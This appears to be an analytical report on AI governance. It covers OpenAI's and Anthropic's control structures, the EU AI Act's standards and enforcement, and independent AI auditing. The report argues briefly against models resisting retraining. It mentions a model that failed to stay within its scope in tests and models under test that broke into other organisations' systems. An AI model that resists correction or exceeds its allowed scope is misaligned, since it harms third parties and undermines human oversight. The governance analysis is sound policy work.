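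This leaves the refusal easy to remove, but a model that resisted retraining could be worse. If it resisted whenever it thought its owner was illegitimate, it would also resist when it was mistaken, and by then the people trying to correct it might have no other way to do so. If the model has to accept retraining, the people who order it have to be constrained instead. The clause would be harder to remove if doing so required the consent of someone those people could not dismiss.

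## Boards and trusts placed above the owner: OpenAI and Anthropic

OpenAI and Anthropic each have a body above the company that its executives cannot formally dismiss. OpenAI has a non-profit foundation, and Anthropic has a group of trustees with no financial stake in the company. An ordinary share carries a right to part of the profits and a vote on the board's members, but a company can issue shares that carry only one of these rights. It can therefore raise billions of dollars from investors who cannot choose its directors, and let people who will never receive a dividend choose them.

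Who chooses the directors matters because the board appoints and dismisses the chief executive, whose staff train the model, write its behaviour standard and release it. In November 2023 OpenAI's directors used that power to dismiss Sam Altman, but he returned as chief executive within days.

### Five days in November 2023

In November 2023 a non-profit's board controlled all of OpenAI, including the subsidiary in which Microsoft and others had invested. The investors had no vote. On 17 November four of the six directors dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive, saying he had not been consistently candid with them. They did not need anyone else's consent. Microsoft, which had committed about $13 billion to OpenAI, learned of the decision only minutes before the public did.

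Five days later OpenAI announced that Altman was coming back, and three of the four directors who had dismissed him left the board. More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees had signed a letter threatening to move to Microsoft unless the board resigned. Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist, signed it although he had voted for the dismissal. Many employees also had money at stake. Investors were about to buy some of their shares at a price that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion, and the sale was in doubt without Altman.

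Microsoft made the threat credible by offering jobs to Altman and to anyone who followed him. It also ran the data centres OpenAI depended on and had a licence to OpenAI's technology, so the staff could have carried on much of their work at Microsoft. The board would have kept the weights, but with few people left to run or improve the models.

The directors also made mistakes. They never gave the staff a detailed explanation, and they named Mira Murati interim chief executive, who soon sided with Altman. A better-prepared board might have held out. The law firm WilmerHale reviewed the affair for the new board and concluded in March 2024 that the old board had acted within its authority, but that Altman's conduct had not required his removal. Altman then regained his board seat.

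### OpenAI's foundation since 2025

In December 2024 OpenAI proposed a new structure that would have ended the non-profit's control. It dropped that part of the plan in May 2025 after talks with the attorneys general of Delaware, where it is incorporated, and California, where it has its headquarters. Attorneys general supervise charities, so they had legal authority over OpenAI that its investors and staff lacked.

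The restructuring took effect in October 2025. The commercial business became OpenAI Group PBC, a public benefit corporation whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside profit. The non-profit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, kept control. Microsoft held roughly 27% of the company immediately afterwards, according to SmartAsset's *OpenAI IPO Date*. The Foundation held about 26%, and employees and other investors held the rest. OpenAI has since sold more shares, which dilutes those stakes. The Foundation's control does not depend on its stake, because it has a separate right to appoint all of the company's directors and to remove them at any time.

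The Foundation also has a Safety and Security Committee. Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, chaired it when the restructuring took effect. The committee can require the company to reduce a risk, and it can halt the release of a model even if the model meets the company's own safety thresholds, but it cannot retrain a model or rewrite the Model Spec.

The attorneys general of California and Delaware allowed OpenAI's restructuring on conditions. On safety and security, the company's directors must consider only OpenAI's mission, not shareholders' returns. The chair of the Safety and Security Committee sits on the Foundation's board but not on the company's, though he may attend the company's board meetings as an observer. OpenAI must also notify the attorneys general of major changes to its governance.

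The main weakness is that the two boards overlap. When the restructuring took effect, Altman and every other Foundation director except Kolter also sat on the company's board. Any of them who voted to replace that whole board would have been voting to remove themselves.

Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and gave it money in its early years, asked a federal court to undo the restructuring and remove Altman. He claimed that Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had betrayed the charity. In May 2026 a jury found that he had sued too late, and the judge accepted its finding. Musk's side said it would appeal. Because the case was decided on timing, it did not settle whether OpenAI had broken a promise to its donors. Musk also owns a competitor, so he had his own interest in the outcome. The attorneys general remain the outsiders best placed to enforce the Foundation's duties.

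In June 2026 OpenAI submitted a draft of its stock-market filing to the regulator, a first step towards selling shares to the public. Wehner (2026), in *OpenAI signals potential stock market debut while weighing private-company advantages*, reported that the draft was confidential, so the public has learned nothing from it yet about who controls the company. SmartAsset cites reports that Altman does not expect a listing before 2027.

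### Anthropic's Trust and its founders' share

Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation. Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023) explains that the company added a trust, whose trustees hold a special class of shares that lets them elect a growing number of directors. By the time Anthropic listed on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026, the Long-Term Benefit Trust could elect four of the company's seven directors, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026).

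*Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) lists the five classes of share described in Anthropic's stock-market filing, along with their holders.

| Class | Who holds it | Votes | Right to profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, the founders and other investors | One per share, but never more than 49.9% in total | Yes |
| F (one share) | A company owned by the seven co-founders | 50.1% on almost everything shareholders decide, including the directors the Trust does not pick | No |
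| T (one share) | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes a majority of the directors | No |
| E | Employees other than the founders | A few specified matters | No |
| N | Mainly business partners, including Amazon and Google | None, unless the law requires it | Yes |

Public investors therefore "generally will not be able to affect the outcome of any matter" put to a shareholder vote, according to the filing.

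The founders' share was a late addition. The Legal 500's *The Growth Equity Docket, No. 7* (2026) compared seven drafts of the filing and found no such share in the first, which left control with the Trust. The share left the Trust its four seats but gave the founders influence over the other three directors and over shareholder proposals. Without it, the public would have had far more influence over both.

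Dario Amodei cannot cast the founders' share alone. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* explains that each founder has one vote on how to cast it, and if no majority agrees, the share follows the split among the Class A votes. The share has no fixed end date, but if fewer than three founders remain in their joint company for 90 days in a row, a 450-day transition begins. Anthropic then cancels the founders' and employees' special shares without paying for them, according to International Business Times' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident*. The Trust would keep its seats, and ordinary shareholders would elect the other directors.

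The trustees serve one-year terms and elect their own successors. Anthropic's executives picked the first five, according to *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, a sceptical essay first published before the Trust had most of its present powers. In October 2026 one of the five seats was empty. The four trustees were Neil "Buddy" Shah, who runs a global health charity; Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, a former Federal Reserve chairman; and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist.

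None of the four made a career in AI safety research. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, calls the Trust a good governance body but not an AI safety body. The same is true of the safety and risk committee on Anthropic's board. The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?* (2026) names its members as Vas Narasimhan, the head of the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. Narasimhan's knowledge of how a regulated industry tests dangerous products is useful, but both men would need someone else to tell them whether a model test was any good.

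Trustees choose directors and give advice, but they do not approve individual models or changes to Claude's constitution. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* points out that they cannot dismiss Amodei directly. The Trust still has strong power on paper, because its four directors could dismiss him if they all voted together, and it could replace any who refused.

For about five months of 2026, the Trust's directors could not outvote the rest of Anthropic's board on most questions. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) describes the board in early October, when one of the Trust's four seats had been vacant since Jay Kreps resigned in May. That left three directors chosen by the Trust and three chosen by shareholders, with the chief executive breaking ties unless he had a conflict of interest. The trustees could have restored the Trust's majority by filling the seat.

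### Who can overrule the Trust

Anthropic said in *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023) that a large enough majority of its stockholders could change the Trust and its powers without the trustees' consent. It presented this as a safeguard in case the Trust experiment went wrong. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* objected that Anthropic had not shown that the Trust could do anything stockholders disliked. Anthropic had not published the trust agreement, so outsiders did not know how large the majority had to be or whether a few big investors could reach it.

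By October 2026 the trust agreement was still private. loops searched the company's charter for a way to override the Trust and found none. The charter allowed the Trust's share to become an ordinary one only if the Trust agreed. loops concluded that any override had to be in the trust agreement.

Mowshowitz reads the stock-market filing later that month as allowing the founders and employees, whom the Trust is supposed to oversee, to overrule it if they act together. Sceptics in 2023 had instead feared outside investors, but Amazon and Google mostly hold non-voting shares.

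Founders and employees were also the groups that defeated OpenAI's board in 2023, without any legal right to overrule the directors. At Anthropic they would have that right. There is a case for this, because trustees who choose their own successors could drift from the company's purpose, and someone has to be able to correct them. Since employees must also agree, the founders cannot overrule the trustees alone. But the override will be least useful as a safeguard when founders and staff want to release a model that the trustees consider unsafe, because they may all own shares that would gain from the release.

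### The pause pledge and GPT-6.1 Astra

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for handling increasingly capable models, used to include a promise to pause if the company could not put adequate safeguards in place. A new version dropped that promise on 24 February 2026. Under the new policy, Anthropic would not pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. The company argued that if it stopped alone, less careful developers would set the pace. The argument is serious, but Anthropic already had competitors when it made the promise in 2023, and it would now keep going when rivals are close, which is when stopping would be most expensive.

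Anthropic's policy has required the board to approve changes after consulting the Trust. The trustees' advice and the directors' votes are not public, so outsiders can't tell whether the trustees agreed that the promise had become unwise or objected and lost. The Trust could not have blocked the change through its own directors. It was due to gain the right to elect a majority of the board by November 2024, but it appointed Narasimhan only in April 2026, so in February it had at most three directors on a board of six.

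On the day Anthropic listed, Amodei made a promise that sounds much like the old one. He said Anthropic would pace its training and deployment, "taking as long as is necessary to have confidence that they are safe", and would not bend to business or political pressure, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. He did not say who would decide whether Anthropic had that confidence. Mowshowitz reads the filing as saying that Anthropic will slow down only if the rest of the industry does, which is hard to reconcile with Amodei's promise.

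A pause would be expensive. The Tech Portal reports that Anthropic has committed about $895 billion to purchases and leases, nearly all for computing and infrastructure, with almost $70 billion due within 12 months. Some of its cloud contracts require payment "regardless of actual usage", so halting a model would reduce Anthropic's income but not those bills. However, Anthropic had almost $132 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September and expected about $79 billion more from the listing. It could afford a pause of several months if its directors wanted one, which gives some support to Amodei's claim that the listing strengthened its position.

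In September 2026, OpenAI shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, after the model did not reliably stay within its given scope in internal tests. The Wall Street Journal broke the news. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee has the power to halt such a release, but it is not publicly known whether the committee ordered the decision, approved it or heard about it afterwards.

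The decision is good evidence that OpenAI will sometimes give up a launch for safety reasons, but not yet that the committee can make it do so. The executives may have wanted to stop anyway, since few customers would pay for an agent that exceeds its instructions. A short public notice after each major review, stating whether the committee approved the release and on what conditions, would show whether the committee ever disagrees with the executives. The notice need not reveal how to misuse the model.

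### Checks on investors, and checks on executives

Defenders of these arrangements can point out that they limit investors' power over the board. When Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms, it risked billions of dollars in revenue. At many companies, angry shareholders could have tried to replace the board. Anthropic's shareholders had little chance of that then and have less now, because the Trust and the founders together elect every director (Popular AI, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*). At OpenAI, investors with a majority of the shares cannot appoint a single director.

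Limiting investors' power also shields executives. Investors usually want higher returns, but they also remove managers who lie to them or take reckless risks. When investors lose that power, the trustees or the foundation must do the job. They get most of their information from staff at the company they are judging, who also run the tests they rely on. Both companies have promised to admit outside evaluators, who could give the trustees and the foundation a second source.

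Under Delaware's rules for public benefit corporations, only shareholders can sue directors for failing to balance profit against the public purpose. They must own at least 2% of the shares or, at a listed company, shares worth at least $2 million if that is less. Anthropic's listing has made it much easier for wealthy investors to sue on this ground. Customers and people harmed by Claude have no such claim unless they own enough shares.

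On the public record, these bodies are much better at resisting investors than at resisting executives. OpenAI's old board is the only one known to have seriously defied its chief executive, and it lost. No public evidence shows that Anthropic's Trust or OpenAI's committee has forced management to do something it opposed. They may have done so privately, and executives may have dropped plans because they expected an objection. But threatening to dismiss an executive has little effect if everyone expects the staff to get the dismissal reversed.

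Some of this can be fixed before a crisis. A foundation or trust can hire its own technical staff, whom the company cannot dismiss, and choose a possible successor to the chief executive in advance. It can also ask the company's cloud suppliers to promise to keep serving the company if the chief executive is dismissed, and not to hire its staff as a group. OpenAI's directors had no such promise in 2023, and Microsoft was free to offer jobs to OpenAI's employees.

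## The European Union's AI Act: separate rule-writers, checkers and enforcers

The European Union's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, splits rule-writing, checking and enforcement among different bodies. The Act sets broad requirements, and private standards bodies work out the technical details for many of them. The company selling a product, or sometimes an outside assessor, checks that it meets the requirements. National authorities enforce most of the rules on AI systems, while the AI Office, part of the European Commission, enforces the rules on general-purpose models such as those behind Claude and ChatGPT.

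Most duties fall on the "provider", the company that develops a model or a system and puts it on the market under its own name. When one company builds a product on another's model, the first is the provider of the system and the second is the provider of the model, and their duties differ.

### Three companies behind a CV-screening tool

Suppose a software firm sells a tool that ranks job applicants by their CVs, and an employer uses it to choose whom to interview. The tool runs on another company's hosted model. The Act lists recruitment among its high-risk uses. It exempts some minor tasks, but never a system that profiles people, as this one does. The tool therefore counts as high-risk, and the software firm has the heaviest duties. The model owner's duties already apply, and those of the software firm and the employer apply from 2 December 2027.

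| Company | Role under the Act | Main duties | Enforcer | What it can stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model owner | Provider of a general-purpose model | Document the model, inform firms that build on it, respect copyright, summarise the training data | AI Office | Access to the model |
| Software firm | Provider of a high-risk system | Manage risks, use suitable data, keep logs, design for human oversight, assess the tool before sale | National authority | The tool, for every employer |
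| Employer | Deployer | Follow the instructions, assign trained people to oversee the tool, keep logs, inform staff and applicants | National authority | Its own use |

The Act classes the most capable models as having "systemic risk". Their owners must also test them for weaknesses and misuse, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from cyberattack, as Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) explains.

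The software firm is responsible for a tool whose most important part, the model, belongs to someone else. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a July law that amended the Act, requires the firm and the model owner to agree in writing on the information, technical access and help the firm needs to comply. A small firm may still struggle to get more than the owner's standard terms, because the owner doesn't have to sell to it.

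The national authority can order the software firm to correct the tool or take it off the market. It can also fine the firm up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, or the lower of the two if the firm is small. An applicant cannot stop the employer from using the tool, but the employer has to tell her about it. If the tool contributes to her rejection, she can ask what part it played and complain to the authority. The airline passenger in the earlier example had no reason to ask anything, because the assistant never mentioned refunds.

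### When a customer becomes a provider

The employer takes over the provider's duties if it puts its own name on the tool or makes a substantial change that the software firm's assessment did not foresee. It also becomes a provider if it changes the purpose of a system that was not high-risk so that it becomes high-risk. A personnel department that starts ranking applicants with a general chatbot could therefore take on duties written for software companies, possibly without realising it.

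The original provider is then no longer responsible for that system, but the amended Act requires it to help the new provider by handing over technical documentation, disclosing known limitations and giving access for testing. It can avoid these duties by clearly specifying in advance that customers may not turn its system into a high-risk one. This exemption is reasonable for a chatbot company, which cannot prepare documents for every use a customer might invent. However, an employer who ignores the restriction takes on all of a provider's duties with no right to the original provider's help.

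The software firm could also become the provider of a model by retraining the one it bought. Commission guidelines from July 2025 suggest that this happens when the retraining uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. A firm that trains a large model further on a few thousand CVs will use far less than that. It remains responsible for the tool as a system, and the original owner remains responsible for the model it released.

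This division depends on knowing where a model ends and a system begins. The Act defines a general-purpose model but not a model in general. Sun, Parker and colleagues (2026), in *Defining AI Models and AI Systems*, reviewed academic papers and more than 80 regulatory, technical and policy documents, and found the boundary ambiguous in many of them. They propose defining a model as its trained parameters and architecture, and a system as the model plus other components, including an interface. Under that definition, a system prompt is part of the system, while fine-tuning changes the model.

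The boundary affects who can repair a fault. Sun and colleagues describe a Chinese case in which a court convicted the developers of a chat app, AlienChat, over obscene output because components they had added to the model had elicited it. If the CV tool ranks women lower because of an instruction in its prompt, the software firm can delete the instruction. If the bias comes from the model's training, the firm can try to compensate for it, but only the model owner can remove it at the source. The national authority can take the tool off the market but has no power over the model, which is the AI Office's responsibility.

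### How a requirement becomes a standard

The Act requires the CV tool to keep logs, but an engineer also needs to know which events to record and in what form. The EU leaves such details to "harmonised standards", as it has for products such as machinery since 1985. The Commission requests a standard from CEN and CENELEC, two private organisations whose members are Europe's national standards bodies. Their joint committee on AI, JTC 21, drafts it. The national bodies then put the draft out for public comment, in a stage called the enquiry, and normally vote on the final text.

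The Commission reviews the finished standard and, if satisfied, cites it in the EU's Official Journal. From then on, authorities must presume that companies following the standard meet the legal requirements it covers. Companies do not have to use a standard, but those that choose not to must show in some other way that they comply, so most will probably use one.

In a February 2026 reply to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, the European Commission said that seven of its officials follow JTC 21 as non-voting observers. The Commission says it is not allowed to interfere in technical content that satisfies the law, but it can refuse to accept a standard. It rejected an existing international standard on AI management, ISO/IEC 42001, because that standard's idea of risk differed fundamentally from the Act's. The European Parliament and member states can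 also object to a standard after the Commission has cited it.

By late 2026 one standard for the Act, EN 18286, had completed the process. CEN and CENELEC adopted it on 12 July and it took legal effect on 14 October, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*. The standard covers only the provider's quality management system, meaning its internal procedures for developing, documenting and monitoring its products, although CEN-CENELEC wrote in *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) that it "changes everything". A provider that follows the standard still has to show separately that its data are suitable and its risk controls work.

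Other standards are well behind schedule. CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026) was still a draft open for comment in May. CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18229-1*, the draft on logging, reached the enquiry stage on 28 May 2026, more than 15 months late, and is planned for publication at the end of May 2027. CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18282*, on cybersecurity, is due in January 2027. If the Commission takes three months to cite the logging standard, as it did with EN 18286, software firms will have about three months to adopt it before the law applies.

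To save time, CEN and CENELEC decided in October 2025 that delayed AI standards could skip the final vote if the enquiry went well. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) states that the committee will then deal with comments from the enquiry in the next version. The first version could therefore gain legal effect with a weakness that an outsider had already spotted.

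### Who sits on JTC 21

Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, complained to the Ombudsman in July 2025 that AI standard-setting was "dominated by a few large companies". Outsiders who want to check this have to trace each expert's employer themselves, because the committee's internal platform shows which national body appointed each expert but not who employs them. The campaigners asked the Commission for the experts' affiliations and one working group's minutes, but the Commission said it held neither.

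A task group within JTC 21 surveyed the experts in March 2025. The Commission says the results show that more than half of the experts are from civil society groups, public authorities or academia, or are independents. This is some evidence against the complaint, but "independents" may include consultants with corporate clients, and the number of experts does not show who has time to attend every meeting and write the text. The public cannot examine the results because they are on the internal platform.

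CEN and CENELEC replied that their rules forbid sharing working documents outside the organisations involved, and that anyone may comment on a finished draft through the national bodies. They also pointed to a public website, a LinkedIn group and a newsletter with about 500 subscribers, and said this was more than they usually did.

The Commission argues that the work needs people who understand the technology, and that companies will be the main users of the standards. It also points out that the conflict-of-interest rules for its own expert groups would exclude anyone who works for an AI provider. These are good reasons to let companies take part but weaker reasons for secrecy, because naming an expert's employer would not exclude anybody. The Commission also argues that disclosing minutes and drafts would harm the commercial interests of CEN and CENELEC, which earn money from selling standards.

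Civil society has a place on the committee. A small-business association leads the working group responsible for the standards on risk, quality management and conformity assessment, and the European consumer body ANEC has experts in every working group. But the work takes years and requires specialist skills. The EU gives ANEC an average of €1.37 million a year and the European Trade Union Confederation €366,000 for work on standards of every kind, not only AI. The Commission's evaluation found that such groups still struggle with the cost and length of the process, and that their participation is fragmented between countries.

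The Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, wrote in April 2026 that important questions about transparency remained open, including access to minutes and the list of participants (European Ombudsman's *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability* (2026)). On 27 November she asked the Commission to make the process more transparent (European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026)), though she can't compel it to do so.

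### The code of practice for general-purpose models

For general-purpose models, the EU has used a voluntary code of practice instead of waiting for standards. Thirteen independent experts led the drafting, with contributions from more than 1,000 companies, academics, civil society groups and others. The Commission published the code in July 2025. Its chapters on transparency and copyright are for all model owners, while the chapter on safety and security is for owners of models with systemic risk. Arab48 names OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral among the signatories. In 2025 Meta refused to sign, and xAI signed only the safety chapter.

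The code's drafters were easier to identify than JTC 21's members, and they did not work for the companies it covers. But the code has less legal force than JTC 21's standards. A company can use it to demonstrate compliance, but signing it creates no presumption that the company complies. A company that does not sign, like Meta, has the same legal duties and must show the AI Office how it meets them.

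The code's drafters can also leave out parts of the Act. The Brussels Times' *Complaints to EU Ombudsman surge as AI chatbots reshape watchdog's role* reports that Anjinho looked into possible gaps between the two, including on energy consumption. She closed the inquiry in October 2026 by encouraging the Commission to fulfil the Act's aims on energy data, according to the European Ombudsman's *Ombudswoman encourages Commission to fulfil AI Act objectives for energy consumption data* (2026).

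### Where one party holds several roles

The software firm assesses the CV tool itself, signs a declaration that it complies and registers it in an EU database. No outsider has to examine the tool before it goes on sale. The high-risk uses that the Act lists by purpose also include education, credit and policing, but only biometric systems among them may currently need an outside assessor. Different rules apply to products that already need outside approval under other EU laws, such as many medical devices.

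Self-assessment is cheap and quick, and the software firm knows its tool better than an assessor would. The firm also risks a fine if its declaration is wrong. But an authority usually needs a reason to investigate. An applicant ranked 80th out of 200 will rarely know whether the tool treated her unfairly, and only someone who can compare many applicants will see a pattern. The software firm and the employer can make that comparison, but neither gains much from finding a problem.

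The Commission also has several roles. It requests the standards, comments on drafts, decides whether to cite the finished standards and, through the AI Office, enforces some of the rules those standards cover. Five of its seven observers on the drafting committee, JTC 21, work in the AI Office unit that supervises the Act's implementation and helped review the drafts in February 2025. Their involvement should catch bad drafts early, but officials who have spent years advising a committee may find it awkward to reject its work.

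The July 2026 law gave the Commission more responsibilities. If a model owner sold its own CV tool, the AI Office would supervise both the tool and the model. It also supervises AI systems built into very large platforms, which should include Grok on X. If a system under its supervision needs an outside assessment before sale, the Commission is responsible for that assessment. One supervisor can see the whole product, which avoids disputes about where the model ends. But if that supervisor misses something, no national authority can step in. A national authority can only ask the AI Office to act, and the Office has four months to say whether it will.

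The same law postponed the high-risk rules, originally due in August 2026. They now apply from 2 December 2027 to uses such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products. Legislators cited the late standards and the slow creation of national authorities. JTC 21, the private committee drafting the standards, therefore helped delay the rules, although it had no formal power to do so.

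Older systems have even longer to comply. If the software firm lawfully puts its tool on the market before December 2027, it can keep selling that version without meeting the new requirements until it significantly changes the design. It is unclear whether switching to a new underlying model counts as such a change, though a new model could alter the rankings more than any redesign by the firm.

### Enforcement against model owners

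The rules for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, but owners of models released before then have until August 2027 to comply. The Commission gained its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, test models, require owners to reduce risks and, as a last resort, restrict a model or have it withdrawn or recalled. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). A panel of 60 independent scientists advises the Commission and can alert it to a dangerous model.

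Under the AI Act, owners have procedural rights that Anthropic lacked when the US government restricted Fable 5. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* explains that a request for information must state its legal basis, purpose and deadline. Before imposing a restriction, the Commission must normally give the company at least ten working days to respond, and it must state its reasons. In an emergency it can act first, but must then hear the company and promptly review the decision. The company can also go to the EU courts.

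The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information in late August 2026. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates them to 24 August, while Mondaq gives 29 August. One set asked about safety, security, outside evaluations and the monitoring of models after release. The other concerned copyright and went to companies that had not published summaries of their training data. The Commission confirmed on 1 September that it had written to more than 30 companies but did not name them, according to Boursorama's *IA : après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations* (2026).

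The requests followed incidents that summer in which OpenAI and Anthropic models under test broke into other organisations' systems. On 11 September a Commission spokesman, Thomas Regnier, said it was "high time for these providers to get their house in order" and mentioned the power to recall models (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). In October the Commission was still reviewing the companies' replies. A request does not imply that a company has broken the law, and by early December no restriction or fine under the new powers was publicly known.

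The AI Office has also opened channels for complaints, for whistleblowers and for firms that build on others' models. The software firm in the example could use the last channel if the model owner withheld information it needed. The AI Office still relies heavily on model owners for information about their models. In September, etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026) reported that the Commission was building its own secure environments to test the most advanced models.

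## Outside auditors: who chooses them, who pays, what they can stop

An outside auditor examines an organisation's work for people who cannot check it themselves, such as shareholders, regulators or the public. The EU relies mostly on companies' own assessments, but in 2026 Illinois, California, the White House and two AI companies looked to private outsiders for an independent view. Their arrangements differ in who picks the auditor, what the auditor sees and who reads the findings, but none lets an auditor stop a model.

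### Two states, an accord and a pledge

Governor JB Pritzker of Illinois signed SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, on 6 July 2026. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes it as the first state law to make large AI developers hire an independent third party to audit them every year. It covers developers of the most advanced models if their revenue exceeded $500 million in the previous year (Latham & Watkins, *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*, 2026). The Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, but the audit requirement starts a year later.

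The auditor must judge whether the developer complied with the Act, but the developer writes much of the standard for compliance. Each developer must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and follow it (DLA Piper, 2026). The framework must cover the subjects listed in LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026), including cybersecurity, internal governance and the risks of using a model inside the company, but the developer decides how much to promise on each. An audit can expose a company that breaks its promises, but it is easier to pass if the company promised little.

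Even so, Illinois requires more than other states do. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) notes that California's and New York's laws on advanced AI rely on developers' own disclosures. Only the Illinois attorney general can enforce the Act, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. For the smallest developer covered, $3 million is 0.6% of annual revenue. That developer might lose more money from customers leaving if a published audit found that it had broken its promises.

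Illinois has created demand for AI audits. In California, Governor Gavin Newsom signed two bills on 9 September that deal with auditors rather than developers. Under SB 813, the state will set up a framework for approving "independent verification organizations" that assess AI systems, according to ISE Magazine's *California Legislature Passes AI Safety Bill Establishing Independent Verification Framework*. AB 1405 creates a state register of AI auditors and sets standards for their independence, transparency and integrity, CIO Dive reports.

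A more ambitious January version of SB 813 would have created a California AI Standards and Safety Commission, according to the California Senate Rules Committee's *SB 813* (2026). The title of the signed act, which GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) reproduces, no longer mentions the commission.

On 29 September President Trump and the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes much of the text. Each company promises to monitor its models during training and use, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator", and have an independent board committee oversee all this. The companies will meet to agree on standards. The accord does not appoint a common auditor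 or prescribe a way of testing, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes. It creates no legal duties. Mascellino's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026) reports that Trump called it morally binding and said that companies should police themselves.

The fourth arrangement came from the companies alone. On 12 September Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access", and Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same. The evaluators would work inside each company, check whether it kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine how it trains models as well as the finished products. Amodei named METR, a non-profit that tests advanced models, as an example.

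| | Illinois SB 315 | California SB 813 and AB 1405 | White House accord | Embedded evaluators |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who writes the standard | State sets the subjects; developer writes its own framework | State, through a framework still to come | The companies together | The company's safety policy, plus the evaluator's own methods |
| Who accredits the auditor | No accrediting body; auditor must be independent | State | Nobody | Nobody; the company sets criteria |
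| Who selects and pays | Developer | Company that wants an audit | Company selects; accord is silent on payment | Company selects; funding varies |
| What the auditor may see | Access that the Act requires | Still to be settled | Whatever the company agrees | Internal systems and staff, within agreed limits |
| Who reads the report | Developer, and the public through required publication | Still to be settled | The company's board committee | Company, then usually the public, after redactions |
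| Who can halt a model | Developer; attorney general can seek fines | Developer | Company | Company |

### The pollution auditors of Gujarat

Under most of these arrangements, the company being audited chooses its auditor. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), the economists Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan describe a two-year experiment in Gujarat, India, that measured how this can affect audits. Plants there that were likely to pollute heavily had to hire a private auditor every year to measure their emissions and report to the state regulator. An auditor who reported high readings risked losing the client, and fees were often too low to pay for proper measurements.

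The researchers worked with the regulator to divide 473 plants at random into two groups. In one, 240 plants kept hiring their own auditors. For the other 233, the researchers assigned auditors at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central fund, so a plant could not choose a lenient auditor or withhold payment from a strict one. Independent engineers then remeasured the same pollutants at a random sample of these plants. In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings had been close to the engineers'.

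The engineers also took measurements at plants that still hired their own auditors. Those auditors had reported that 7% of plants broke the legal limit for particulates, the fine solid matter in smoke. The engineers found that 59% did. Many of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit, which is where an auditor would put an invented number to make it look believable.

Under the new system, auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a reading complied. Some audit firms worked in both groups, and they reported more truthfully where the plant was not paying them, so much of the improvement came from better incentives rather than better auditors. The plants responded by cutting pollution by 0.21 standard deviations, a modest amount compared with the usual differences between plants, and the dirtiest plants cut theirs the most. Plants had good reason to pollute less because the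 regulator could order them to close and now had more accurate reports.

Because the researchers introduced random assignment, central payment and re-checks together, they could not fully separate their effects. A government that copied only one of these changes might see much less benefit.

### How the AI arrangements compare

Illinois has mostly reproduced the system that failed in Gujarat, because an auditor who wants next year's contract has a reason to go easy on the developer. AI developers are also far bigger clients than Gujarati dye works, and there are very few of them. The Act requires the auditor to be independent and the results to be published. An auditor who missed a fault that later became public would lose its reputation, but Gujarat's auditors faced the same risk and it did little to keep them honest.

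California is better placed to adopt the Gujarat design because it will have its own list of approved auditors. It could assign them to developers at random and pay them from a levy on the industry. So far it has only provided for the list. Under the accord, companies don't have to choose from a list.

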